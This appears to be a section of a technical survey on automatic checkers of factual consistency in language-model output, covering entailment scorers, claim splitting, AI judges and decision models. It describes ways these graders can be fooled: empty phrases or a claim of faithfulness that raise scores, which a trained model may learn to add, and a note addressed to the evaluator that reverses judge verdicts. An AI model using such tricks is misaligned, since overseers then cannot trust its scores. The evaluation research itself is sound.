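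Many later checkers merge contradiction and neutral into one label, "unsupported", which suits the definition of consistency but hides how serious each problem is. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings*, Hasan (2026) ran a standard entailment model on 400 sentences from language models' answers about disease outbreaks, comparing each with a reference passage. The model labelled 61.5% neutral, 32.8% contradiction and 5.8% entailment. Merging the first two labels would make about 94% of the sentences unsupported, without separating extra details from outright errors.

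FactCC, from 2020, was an early classifier of this kind. Its developers trained it on summaries that they had altered artificially, so that it would learn to detect contradictions with the source. SummaC, from 2022, used existing entailment models and compared the texts sentence by sentence. For each output sentence, it takes the highest entailment score from any source sentence, and then it averages these scores:

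$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,E(s_j, o_i)$$

Here $E(s_j, o_i)$ is the probability that source sentence $s_j$ entails output sentence $o_i$, and $n$ is the number of output sentences. With invented probabilities, the faulty summary from the start of the report would get these scores:

| Output sentence | Entailment from "Take one tablet twice a day with food." | Entailment from "Do not drink alcohol." | Best |
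|---|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet twice a day with food. | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Alcohol is fine. | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The average is 0.50. SummaC therefore shares the weakness of LangCheck's default scorer, and the weakness gets worse as the summary gets longer. If nine of ten sentences scored 0.98 and the one about alcohol scored 0.02, the average would be 0.88, and the summary would pass most cut-offs. Using the lowest sentence score instead would expose the error, but one false alarm would then be enough to fail a long, faithful summary.

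Comparing single sentences also penalises an output sentence that combines two source sentences. "Take one tablet twice a day with food and avoid alcohol" is faithful to the leaflet, but neither leaflet sentence entails all of it, so even its highest score could be low. SummaC also presents a version that replaces the maximum with a trained rule for combining the scores. On a later benchmark, this version had a balanced accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 67.9% for the version that uses the maximum.

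### How MiniCheck learned from synthetic documents

AlignScore, from 2023, is a RoBERTa encoder with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 4.7 million examples from a wide range of tasks. It too splits the texts and combines the scores of the parts.

*MiniCheck* (2024) argues that such checkers can overlook one of several facts in a sentence and that they struggle when the evidence for a fact is spread over several source sentences. Its developers used GPT-4 to write most of the training data they built to target both problems.

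One method starts from a human-written claim, which GPT-3.5 splits into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined, then writes a document that restates all these sentences in its own words. If the fact is "Maria can take the tablets", the two sentences might be "The tablets are safe for anyone over 65" and "Maria is 70". This document supports the claim. GPT-4 then writes another document that leaves out Maria's age and so no longer supports it. The two documents share most of their content, so a model can't tell them apart by counting the words each shares with the claim.

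The other method starts from a real document. GPT-4 summarises part of it in one sentence, and the developers delete the source sentences one at a time, checking each time which facts in the summary still have support. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples, to which the developers added 21,000 difficult pairs from an existing entailment dataset. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter Flan-T5 model on all 35,000, a training set less than a hundredth the size of AlignScore's.

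### Small checkers on LLM-AggreFact

The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten sets of claims from summaries, answers to questions and Wikipedia. Each claim comes with a document and a human label of supported or unsupported. An eleventh set, RAGTruth, was added later, and the test split now has 29,320 claims. A model's score is its balanced accuracy averaged across the sets, so RAGTruth, which contributes more than half of the claims, has the same weight as WiCE, which has 358.

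| Checker | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simple rule | 60 million | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck | 770 million | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, as tested in 2024 | not public | 75.3% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1% |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% |

The first four scores cover the original ten sets, so they are not exactly comparable with the rest.

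MiniCheck's developers reported GPT-4-level accuracy on average, at about one 400th of the cost. Checking the 13,000 test claims then in the benchmark cost $0.24 with MiniCheck, at $0.80 an hour for a graphics processor, and $107 with GPT-4. Accuracy varied by dataset: GPT-4 scored eight points higher on WiCE, and MiniCheck scored three points higher on a set of news summaries. These accuracy and cost comparisons reflect the models and prices of 2024. Cost matters because a single answer can require many checks, and LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* warns that verifying a response with GPT-4 could easily cost over ten times as much as writing it.

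Small checkers are still close to the top. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that decision models held the first five places among published systems by 15 November 2026. The checker they sell combines three models and scored 79.51%, about the same as the best single model. The 95% interval around that score is two points wide, so gaps of less than a point mean little. A gap of two points could be real, since the checker's 1.66-point lead over one of its component models was statistically significant on the same claims.

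Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) fine-tuned ThinknCheck, a very small model with one billion parameters, to write a short explanation before its verdict. It scored 78.1%, compared with 57.5% when trained to give only the verdict. Its training examples came from the benchmark's own development split, so they covered the same eleven kinds of text as the test. MiniCheck's training data contained none of the benchmark's examples, so a comparison between the two favours ThinknCheck.

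Both models fail at arithmetic. On claims that Rao and colleagues made from school mathematics problems, ThinknCheck was right 52.2% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck 51.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Extra training on science and arithmetic raised ThinknCheck's accuracy to 61.0%. Neither model is therefore reliable for confirming a total daily dose when the source lists only the separate doses.

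A high average doesn't guarantee the best result on every kind of text. *FactCG* (2025) trained small checkers on synthetic claims that require several steps of evidence. One of them scored 70.1% on AggreFact-CNN, a set of summaries of full-length news articles, where the six published systems with the highest averages scored between 63.9% and 67.8%. Scores on ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions, have barely improved. AlignScore scored 58.3% and GPT-4 59.2% in the 2024 tests, and the best of those six systems scores 60.6%. The labels or documents may be partly responsible, since such different models score about the same.

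### Splitting a text into claims

*Claim decomposition* splits an output into single statements, often called atomic facts, and checks each one separately. FActScore, a 2023 method for checking biographies written by language models, made this approach well known. A biography of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 facts. Comparing each fact against five documents required 130 to 205 entailment checks per biography.

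The usual score is precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims in the output}}$$

Suppose an assistant summarises the leaflet as "Take one tablet twice a day with food. Alcohol is fine, and so is driving."

| Claim | Supported by the leaflet? |
|---|---|
| Each dose is one tablet. | yes |
| The patient takes a dose twice a day. | yes |
| The patient takes the tablets with food. | yes |
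| Alcohol is fine. | no (contradicted) |
| Driving is fine. | no (absent) |

The precision is 3/5, or 0.6. The two unsupported claims count equally, although one reverses a warning and the other might be true. The result also depends on how finely the program splits the text. If it had treated the dose and its frequency as one claim, the precision would be 2/4, or 0.5.

Precision doesn't measure omissions. "Take the tablets with food" has a precision of 1, so rewarding precision alone encourages a model to say less. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) therefore also measures recall, the share of the expected facts that the output contains. RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents, has a factual correctness score that splits both the output and a reference answer into claims, then computes precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1. If the leaflet's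 four facts (the dose, the frequency, the food and the ban on alcohol) served as the reference, the summary about driving would have a recall of 3/4 and an F1 of 0.67. Measuring recall requires somebody to decide which facts a good output must include, and this RAGAS score measures agreement with a reference answer, which may not match the source.

Splitting can also remove the context that gives a statement its meaning. If an output reads "Adults take two tablets. Children take half that", the claim "Children take half that" is impossible to check alone. Splitting can drop conditions too, turning "Do not take the tablets if you are pregnant" into "Do not take the tablets", which a checker would rightly reject even though the original sentence was faithful.

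One remedy is to rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense without the others. *MiniCheck* tested this with GPT-4, which changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences, depending on the dataset. The rewriting did not improve any checker's accuracy, probably because each document was about the same subject as its claim, so a checker could work out what "it" or "that" referred to. The developers still consider rewriting important when a program has to search for the documents first.

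Splitting sentences into facts did little to improve accuracy in the same tests. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points while its cost roughly doubled, and the main MiniCheck model lost 1.4 points. There is better evidence for splitting a longer text into sentences. In AggreFact-CNN, each claim is a whole summary of about three sentences. Hobbs and Hinson's checker, which checks the summary in parts, caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models caught only 21 when given each summary whole. Hobbs and Hinson attribute eight of the checker's 15 extra correct verdicts to checking one sentence at a time, although AI agents did that error analysis and nobody checked it by hand. The same checker was too strict on WiCE, where it accepted only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the component model, partly because it rejected fair paraphrases and claims with a trivial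 missing detail.

Splitting a summary into separate claims should at least make an error easier to find, but it can leave unclear what is wrong. Peisakhovsky and colleagues give the example of a text in which the police investigate Philips and let it continue trading. In the summary, the police order Amazon to cease operations. Marking that claim as unsupported doesn't show whether the company, the order or both are wrong. The wrong name also makes several other claims false, so precision counts one error several times. The researchers prefer a written description of each error, which a language model can produce directly.

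### Equal accuracy with different errors

Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can produce very different error rates for the same system. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 claims are unsupported, a true error rate of 10%. A lenient checker accepts 90% of the supported claims and catches 60% of the unsupported ones, so it flags 90 + 60 = 150 claims. A strict checker accepts 60% and catches 90%, so it flags 360 + 90 = 450. Both have a balanced accuracy of 75%, but the chatbot's apparent error rate is 15% with the lenient checker and 45% with the strict one.

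Godbole and Jia (2025) found this problem in practice in *Verify with Caution*, which compared two GPT models and three versions of MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact. On summaries of broadcast interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the rate of unsupported claims by 12.3 percentage points and a small MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2, although the two had the same balanced accuracy. The errors were larger for whole summaries, which fail if they contain a single unsupported claim.

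The checkers also disagreed about which claims were wrong. For each dataset, Godbole and Jia calculated the share of claims flagged by either GPT-4-turbo or the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck that both had flagged. It was below half in 5 of 14 datasets. Developers may therefore work on different problems depending on which checker they use to study a system's mistakes.

Comparisons between systems were more reliable than the error rates themselves. GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of systems and the larger MiniCheck 20%, but in these cases the checker's results showed a significant difference where people's labels showed none, or the reverse. No checker ranked a system significantly higher when the labels showed that the other was clearly better.

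Godbole and Jia identified two causes of error. The first is word overlap. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the source, and they wrongly rejected many supported claims that shared little. The checkers tend to miss errors like the one in the leaflet summary that changes only the alcohol warning. Rao and colleagues found the same reliance on word overlap in ThinknCheck, and one training method made it worse by teaching the model to approve claims that reused phrases from the document.

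The second cause is that some checkers cut a long document into pieces and accept a claim only if a single piece supports it. If a contract gives the price on page 1 and the discount on page 9, no single piece supports a claim about the final price. When Godbole and Jia ran the larger MiniCheck on 500-token pieces, it rejected more claims, particularly those whose wording was spread over several pieces.

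Adjusting the cut-off using human labels was the most effective remedy. On one part of RAGTruth, choosing the cut-off at which the checker's error rate for one system matched the human rate, then applying it to five other systems, reduced the average misestimate from 14.4 points to 3.4. Choosing the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy instead raised the average misestimate to 20.2, because balanced accuracy gives unsupported claims half the weight however rare they are, which can favour a checker that flags too much.

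These results assume that the human labels are right, as Godbole and Jia acknowledge, but such labels can be wrong. Peisakhovsky and colleagues re-examined 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled as consistent and found errors in 128 of them. Some of a checker's apparent false alarms may therefore be correct.

Newer evaluations report both kinds of error, as advised. Hobbs and Hinson state that their checker keeps 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones, and Do Rosario and Atef include a separate column for the share of unsupported claims that each system approves.

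### Scores that rise when a text gains nothing

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tests whether consistency scores respond to facts or to superficial features. It examines SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (the default consistency scorer in LangCheck), a scorer based on question answering, and a prompted GPT-4o-mini.

One study started with inconsistent summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. A good scorer should give the corrected version a higher score and barely change its score for a harmless paraphrase. Scores from SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore often changed too much after harmless edits. With most of the scorers, adding a random sentence from the source to an inconsistent summary also raised its score substantially, although the original error was still there. MiniCheck and UniEval tended to give lower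 scores to rewrites that expressed the same meaning with a negation.

The researchers then looked for phrases that were common in high-scoring summaries and found "the document discusses", which contains no fact and isn't a complete sentence. When they submitted it in place of a summary, SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored it more than 0.2 higher on average than the real summaries. Adding it, or a sentence asserting that the summary was faithful, to the end of a real summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the factual errors did. In one example, AlignScore gave a statement about the release date of the PlayStation 4 a score of 0.33, which rose to 0.76 with the added assertion.

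Averaging explains part of the effect. Adding an empty sentence that scored 0.80 to the faulty leaflet summary would raise SummaC's average from 0.50 to 0.60, while the lowest sentence score would stay at 0.02. MiniCheck scores the text as a whole rather than averaging sentence scores, so it has probably learned to associate such phrases with supported claims. In one case its score rose from 0.005 to 0.49, but this is still just below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the verdict would have stayed the same. The average increases therefore don't show how many verdicts an empty phrase would reverse.

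One could object that no normal summary ends this way, so the scorers had no chance to learn how to treat it. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present these scorers as suitable for any document and summary. The objection has some force for ordinary monitoring, where nobody is trying to raise the score, but much less when a developer trains a model to get high consistency scores, because the model may learn to add such phrases without anyone intending it. Ramprasad and Wallace used GPT-4 to write the edits meant to be harmless, a few of which may have introduced real errors that deserved a lower score.

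In one study, every scorer did worse on summaries where superficial features pointed to the wrong answer. These summaries were selected by training a simple classifier on features such as word overlap and keeping the examples it got confidently wrong. Examples with incorrect human labels would also end up in this group, so part of the drop may come from labeling errors.

GPT-4o-mini was the least affected by empty phrases, though it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues cite the limitations of current detectors as a reason for going beyond the small detector that their company, Vectara, had used to rank language models since 2023. A developer who keeps a small checker can run the same test on it by adding an empty sentence to a few hundred outputs and counting how many verdicts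 change.

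## AI judges and decision models as checkers of factual consistency

An AI judge can check an output against its source without special training, and the prompt determines how much detail it returns. For the leaflet summary that allows both alcohol and driving, a developer can ask for one overall verdict, which should be "inconsistent". The developer can also split the summary into five claims and ask for a verdict on each, and the judge should mark two as unsupported. Or the developer can ask for a description of each error, and the judge should report that the alcohol advice contradicts the leaflet and that the leaflet doesn't mention driving.

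### One verdict, a verdict per claim or a list of errors

Peisakhovsky and colleagues compared these approaches on 1,265 summaries, most of which contained at least one error. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024. The final output of each approach was a list of error descriptions, which GPT-4o matched against a list written by human annotators. The table gives averages over the four judges.

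| What the judge did | Real errors found | Reported errors that were real | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned in writing, then listed every error | 57% | 64% | 0.60 |
| Split the summary into facts and checked each one | 48% | 66% | 0.55 |
| Gave an overall verdict, then listed errors only if it was "inconsistent" | 42% | 76% | 0.54 |
| Listed errors only in summaries that people had marked inconsistent | 57% | 72% | 0.63 |

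The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.67 by listing errors directly. It found about two thirds of the errors, and about a third of the errors it reported were not real.

Asking for an overall verdict first made the judges too lenient, so they passed many faulty summaries without looking for individual errors. Even when only the verdict mattered, judges did better when the researchers asked for a full list of errors and counted any summary with at least one listed error as inconsistent. A developer who needs only a yes or no may therefore get better results by asking for the list.

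Telling a judge in advance that a summary contains errors did not help. On summaries that did contain errors, the hint increased the share of errors the judge found by only about one percentage point and reduced the share of its reports that were correct from 72% to 67%.

The result for splitting is less clear, because its lower score may come partly from how the researchers adapted the method to their format. They had to add a step that merged repeated reports of the same error, and they acknowledge that the adaptation was difficult.

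To find out why judges accepted so many true statements that were absent from the source, the researchers had people replace the true detail with a false one of the same kind, for example by changing London to another British city in a summary of an article that named no city. The judge caught 88.1% of the false versions. It might have caught a few of the errors it originally missed on a second attempt, but probably not nearly that many. The judge was apparently checking the summary partly against its background knowledge.

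Apart from flagged omissions, the most common false alarms came from missed deductions. For example, a judge might reject "The daily dose is two tablets" because the leaflet never states a daily total, even though the total can be worked out from the leaflet. Less often, judges flagged a harmless rewording or a statement that appeared in neither text.

### Measuring how wrong an answer is

Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether scores fall steadily as an answer gets worse. They took 100 questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset, each with a reference answer, and had a language model write five versions of each answer. The first was a faithful paraphrase, and each later version kept the previous one's errors and added a similar number of new ones. In the last version, about a fifth of the facts were still correct.

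They then scored all 500 answers against the reference answers in three ways. Six judges gave a score from 1 to 5 using a rubric. RAGAS's factual correctness metric split both texts into claims and compared them. A cheaper variant used a language model to split the texts and an entailment model to compare the claims. A *Pearson correlation* of −1 would mean that the score falls in a straight line as the error level rises. *Kendall's τ* measures only whether the scores are in the right order.

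| Method | Language model | Pearson | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (best of six) | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Judge (worst of six) | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim splitting plus entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claim splitting plus entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that methods with explicit steps detect factual errors much better than AI judges do, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. All six judges in their 2025 experiments were small or are now old. RAGAS's lead could also come partly from its language model, GPT-4o-mini, which none of the judges used. Llama 3.3 allows a cleaner comparison because it was used in both groups. The correlation was −0.74 when it acted as a judge and −0.83 when it split the claims for an entailment model.

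The design of the test also favours claim splitting. If each level makes another fifth of the facts wrong, the share of supported claims falls in a straight line, from 1 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and its correlation with the level is −1. The judges' rubric doesn't have even steps, since 5 means fully accurate, 3 means "some inaccuracies" and 1 means mostly wrong. A judge could reasonably apply this rubric and score the five versions 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which would give a correlation of −0.94.

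The uneven steps therefore explain only a little of the gap. Most of it must come from judges giving different scores to answers at the same error level, which may be partly justified because some errors matter more than others. For example, in the altered answers to a question about whom the United States won its independence from, the first three change dates and other details, and only the last gives the wrong country, replacing British rule with Spanish rule. A claim count gives this error the same weight as a wrong date. A judge that gave its lowest score only to the last answer would have a weaker correlation but might be more useful to a reader.

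Claim splitting is therefore a good way to measure how much of an answer is wrong, but the test doesn't show that it is better at finding individual errors. In the study of error lists, judges found fewer errors when they worked fact by fact.

### How a decision model works

Decision models save time and money because they don't generate text. According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the model receives a state, a question and a set of options in words, and scores all the options in a single pass. For a consistency check, the state is the source and the output, and the two options might be "contains an unsupported claim" and "every claim is supported". The best-known example is Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026. It accepts yes-or-no questions, choices among named options and ratings on an ordered scale.

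TypeSafe has not published how Jev works, but Li and Wagle (2026) show in *LLM-as-Jev* that an ordinary language model can do the same job. They number the options and end the prompt where the model would write the number of its answer. They then read the model's probability for each number, without generating any text, and divide it by the total for all the listed options. This extends the graded yes-or-no score for AI judges to any number of options.

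With this method, an unmodified model with four billion parameters (Qwen3.5-4B) correctly answered 81.4% of 231 public test questions for decision models, the same share as when it wrote its answers out. Light fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 84.0%, but letting it reason in writing before it chose raised it to 94.8%.

Jev also saves a lot of money. It charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so checking an answer against a source costs about 0.004 cents if the two total 1,000 tokens.

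### Five kinds of error

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, on 9,852 items from six datasets. The items were divided into five kinds of error. Perplexity's pplx-decider had the highest balanced accuracy of the decision models on four of the five kinds.

| Kind of error | Items | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol |
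|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 1,621 | pplx-decider, 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Invents facts or overclaims | 1,616 | GPT-6 Luna, 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Conflicts with the source or goes beyond it | 2,675 | pplx-decider, 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | 1,646 | pplx-decider, 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Breaks an instruction | 2,294 | pplx-decider, 71.1% | 78.9% |

Only the third row concerns factual consistency. Its items all come from RAGTruth, a set of answers, summaries and descriptions of data that six older language models wrote from supplied sources. Every model in the test received the same written criterion, under which an unsupported claim counted as an error even if it might be true, and omissions were to be ignored. The judges from 2024 had often gone wrong on both points.

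The equal scores of pplx-decider and GPT-6 Sol hide opposite errors.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Faulty responses missed | Good responses flagged | Cost of all 2,675 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 75.8% | 41% | 7% | $0.18 |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 68.2% | 60% | 3% | $1.09 |
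| GPT-6 Luna | 64.0% | 2% | 70% | $0.44 |

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers contain an unsupported claim. At these rates, pplx-decider would flag about 97 answers, 68 or 69 of them correctly. GPT-6 Sol would flag about 353, 94 of them correctly. A hospital with staff to read every flagged answer would probably prefer GPT-6 Sol, while a shop that hides flagged answers automatically would be better off with pplx-decider. A different probability cut-off might make the two models' results more alike, but Liu and colleagues compared their verdicts only at 0.5.

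The tie also depends on which model wrote the responses. On responses from Llama 2 models, pplx-decider had a balanced accuracy of 85% and GPT-6 Sol 78%. On the 891 responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest models in the set, pplx-decider fell to 54%, barely above chance, while GPT-6 Sol scored 80% and Jev 66%. One likely reason for pplx-decider's drop is that stronger models make fewer errors per response. When a response contained a single annotated error, pplx-decider caught it 57% of the time, compared with 96% when there were three or more. GPT-6 Sol caught 91% of the single errors. Current chatbots write better than GPT-4 did, so pplx-decider will probably score below 82.7% on their answers.

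Which model did better also depended on the type of text. GPT-6 Sol led by 82% to 72% on summaries, the two were level on answers to questions, and pplx-decider led by 86% to 79% on descriptions of structured data. The comparison may understate what GPT-6 Sol can do, because it had to give a verdict and a probability without any explanation. Liu and colleagues tried only one prompt for each kind of error.

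GPT-6 Sol's lead in checking instructions was widest when the rules were in a system prompt, at 85% to 68%. Checking such rules often takes several steps, such as counting words or comparing an answer with an earlier turn of a conversation, and decision models cannot write those steps down.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A decision model's probabilities make it possible to combine it with a better judge. The cheap model checks every item first. If its most probable verdict reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, that verdict is final. Otherwise the item goes to the stronger judge, which decides without seeing the first verdict. The average cost per item is roughly

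$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the cheap and the strong judge and $e$ is the share of items passed on. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured $0.044 per 1,000 judgments for Jev and $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. Passing on 17% of items would then cost about $2.11 per 1,000.

This saves money without losing accuracy only if the cheap model's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Jev was right on 97.8% of the items where its confidence was 1 and on 55.1% of those where it was below 0.6. Jev made 96 errors on the items below 0.6, and GPT-6 Astra corrected 63 of them.

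*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested the same idea with Jev or pplx-decider as the first judge and Claude Opus 5.5 as the second.

| Study and test | Passed on | Combined accuracy | Strong judge alone | Share of strong judge's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: answers with supplied evidence (HaluEval) | 17% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 20% |
| Li and colleagues: 1,610 answer pairs | 31% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |
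| Li and colleagues: 570 harder pairs, run live | 74% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |
| Subramanian: which answer follows the instruction (LLMBar) | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% | not given |
| Subramanian: which answer is correct (JudgeBench) | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% | not given |

Only the HaluEval row tests consistency with a source, and Li and colleagues chose its threshold after seeing the results. The fixed-threshold tests are better evidence that the method works, but they all used pairs of answers. HaluEval is also easy in one respect, because only 129 of its 3,000 answers are longer than twenty words. On 400 longer summaries from the same source, Jev agreed with the labels 69.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 69.3%.

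Still, consistency checking should suit this arrangement better than most tasks. Li and colleagues found that Jev stayed within about two points of GPT-6 Astra when the verdict could be read directly from the text, but trailed by 14 points on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. In Subramanian's experiment, Jev chose the correct answer in 82.3% of JudgeBench pairs on its own and in 91.4% when it could compare each answer with a reference answer from GPT-5.6. In consistency checking, the source likewise gives the model something to compare with. The exceptions are claims that the model must work out, such as a total dose, and perhaps long documents, because even the best decision models trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points on long inputs.

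The second judge does not have to be the most expensive one. On the pooled public tests, Jev with GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge reached 91.2% at 17% of the fee for GPT-6 Astra, which reached 90.0% alone.

#### Choosing the threshold

No threshold suits every task. To stay within half a point of GPT-6 Astra, Li and colleagues needed to pass on nothing in one set of answer pairs, 11% of HaluEval and 90% of JudgeBench. They recommend choosing the threshold on about 100 labelled items from the task itself, after running both judges on all of them. For each item, let $d$ be 1 if the combination is right and the strong judge wrong, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if they are equally right or wrong. With $\bar d$ as the average, $s$ as the standard deviation and $n$ as the number of items, a threshold is acceptable if

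$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

The left-hand side is a cautious estimate of the change in accuracy, so the rule allows a loss of at most two points after allowing for some sampling error. If the combination loses two items in 100 and gains none, the average is −0.02, which is within the two-point limit. However, $s$ is 0.14 and the cautious estimate is −0.043, so the rule requires a stricter threshold. In simulations, using the average alone led to a loss of more than two points in 40% to 50% of cases. The cautious rule reduced that to about 5%.

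#### When confidence misleads

High confidence does little to protect against errors when the text differs from the text used to set the threshold. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found that a threshold calibrated on clean text failed on noisy text, and that a single typo could reverse a decision to which the model had assigned a probability of 0.9999. Training with noisy examples improved accuracy on noisy text without reducing it on clean text.

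Calibration also varies with the task. Subramanian measured an expected calibration error of 0.019 for Jev on pairs of answers, lower than for any of the general judges. Across the five kinds of error studied by Liu and colleagues, Jev and three other decision models had average calibration errors of 0.083 to 0.136, and all four were overconfident. GPT-6 Luna was the worst case on source consistency, where it was right less than half the time even when its confidence was as high as 0.95. GPT-6 Sol is no better as a first judge, because it expressed at least 90% confidence in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors.

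A model may also be confidently wrong because the text misled it. Jev's confidence was a less reliable guide when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one. Subramanian appended a note addressed to the evaluator to wrong answers, which reversed between 0% and 49% of correct verdicts, depending on the decision model, and 23.3% for Jev. Similarly, a sentence asserting that a summary is faithful can raise an entailment scorer's score. The second judge can't correct errors it shares with the first, even when the first passes the case on.

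Liu and colleagues tried a cheaper arrangement that used only decision models. For source consistency, they sent Jev the 20% of items on which pplx-decider was least confident. This raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, at about 1% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. However, they had chosen the 20% share using the same items they tested on. When they chose the share using separate items, balanced accuracy was 84.2%, still clearly better than pplx-decider alone but no longer clearly better than GPT-6 Sol. The method gave no gain on self-contradictions and almost none on instructions.

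### When the benchmark labels are wrong

All of these accuracy figures are calculated as if the human labels were correct. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues tested that assumption in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), using two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find unsupported content in each summary and collected the cases where either model's answer differed from the human label. Two people then reviewed all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

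| Dataset | Model | Accuracy with original labels | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-C (235 summaries) | GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| QAGS-C | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| SummEval (1,600 summaries) | GPT-5 Mini | 88.7% | about 91.0% |
| SummEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9% | about 90.7% |

When the two models agreed on an answer that contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. The reviewers decided that most of the disputed summaries contained an error, so the share of faulty summaries rose in both datasets.

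The size of the improvement is doubtful. Both reviewers co-wrote the study, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding, so a persuasive but wrong explanation could have swayed them. They also did not review summaries on which both models and the label agreed, so any error that all three shared still counts as a correct answer. The SummEval figures assume that the 142 unreviewed cases would have turned out like the first 100.

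Some disagreements also come from the rule that combines several opinions into one label. SummEval's rule counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5, whereas QAGS-C takes a majority vote on each sentence. If two experts find a one-sentence summary faultless and the third has a small doubt, the summary is inconsistent under SummEval's rule but consistent under QAGS-C's.

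Li and colleagues did a more careful check on 240 HaluEval answers. Their reviewer saw neither the labels nor the judges' verdicts, although the review again covered mainly answers that at least one judge had apparently got wrong. Both judges had disagreed with the original labels on 26 answers, and the evidence did not support 24 of those labels. Correcting the labels reduced Jev's errors from 30 to 10 and GPT-6 Astra's from 32 to 4. This changed which judge looked better and raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 86.7% to 98.3%.

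If label errors are random, their effect is easy to calculate. A checker with a true accuracy of $a$, tested on labels of which a share $\varepsilon$ is wrong, has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon$$

If a checker is right 95% of the time, the labels are wrong 8% of the time, and their errors are independent, the checker's measured accuracy will be 87.8%. Many consistency checkers have measured accuracies in the eighties or below, so some of their apparent errors may be errors in the labels. A gap of one or two points between two checkers is weak evidence about which is better, even when the test is large enough to make the gap statistically significant, because a larger test doesn't correct the labels.

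However, label errors are probably not random. Annotators seem to overlook errors more often than they invent them, which penalises strict checkers in particular. RAGTruth's annotators marked 1,732 responses as free of errors, and GPT-6 Sol flagged 28.8% of them. If the annotators had overlooked an error in a tenth of those responses and GPT-6 Sol had caught every one, its balanced accuracy would be about 87%. Because pplx-decider flagged only 3.2% of the same responses, its balanced accuracy would be at most about 81%, and the two models would no longer be tied.

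## Three criteria scored on the same outputs

Text detoxification means rewriting an abusive sentence so that it is less toxic, keeps its meaning and reads naturally. Most of the studies described so far tested one criterion at a time, on different texts with different labels, so a scorer may have looked good because its test was easy. In detoxification, people can label every rewrite on all three criteria, so researchers can see which kind of scorer agrees best with those labels on each criterion.

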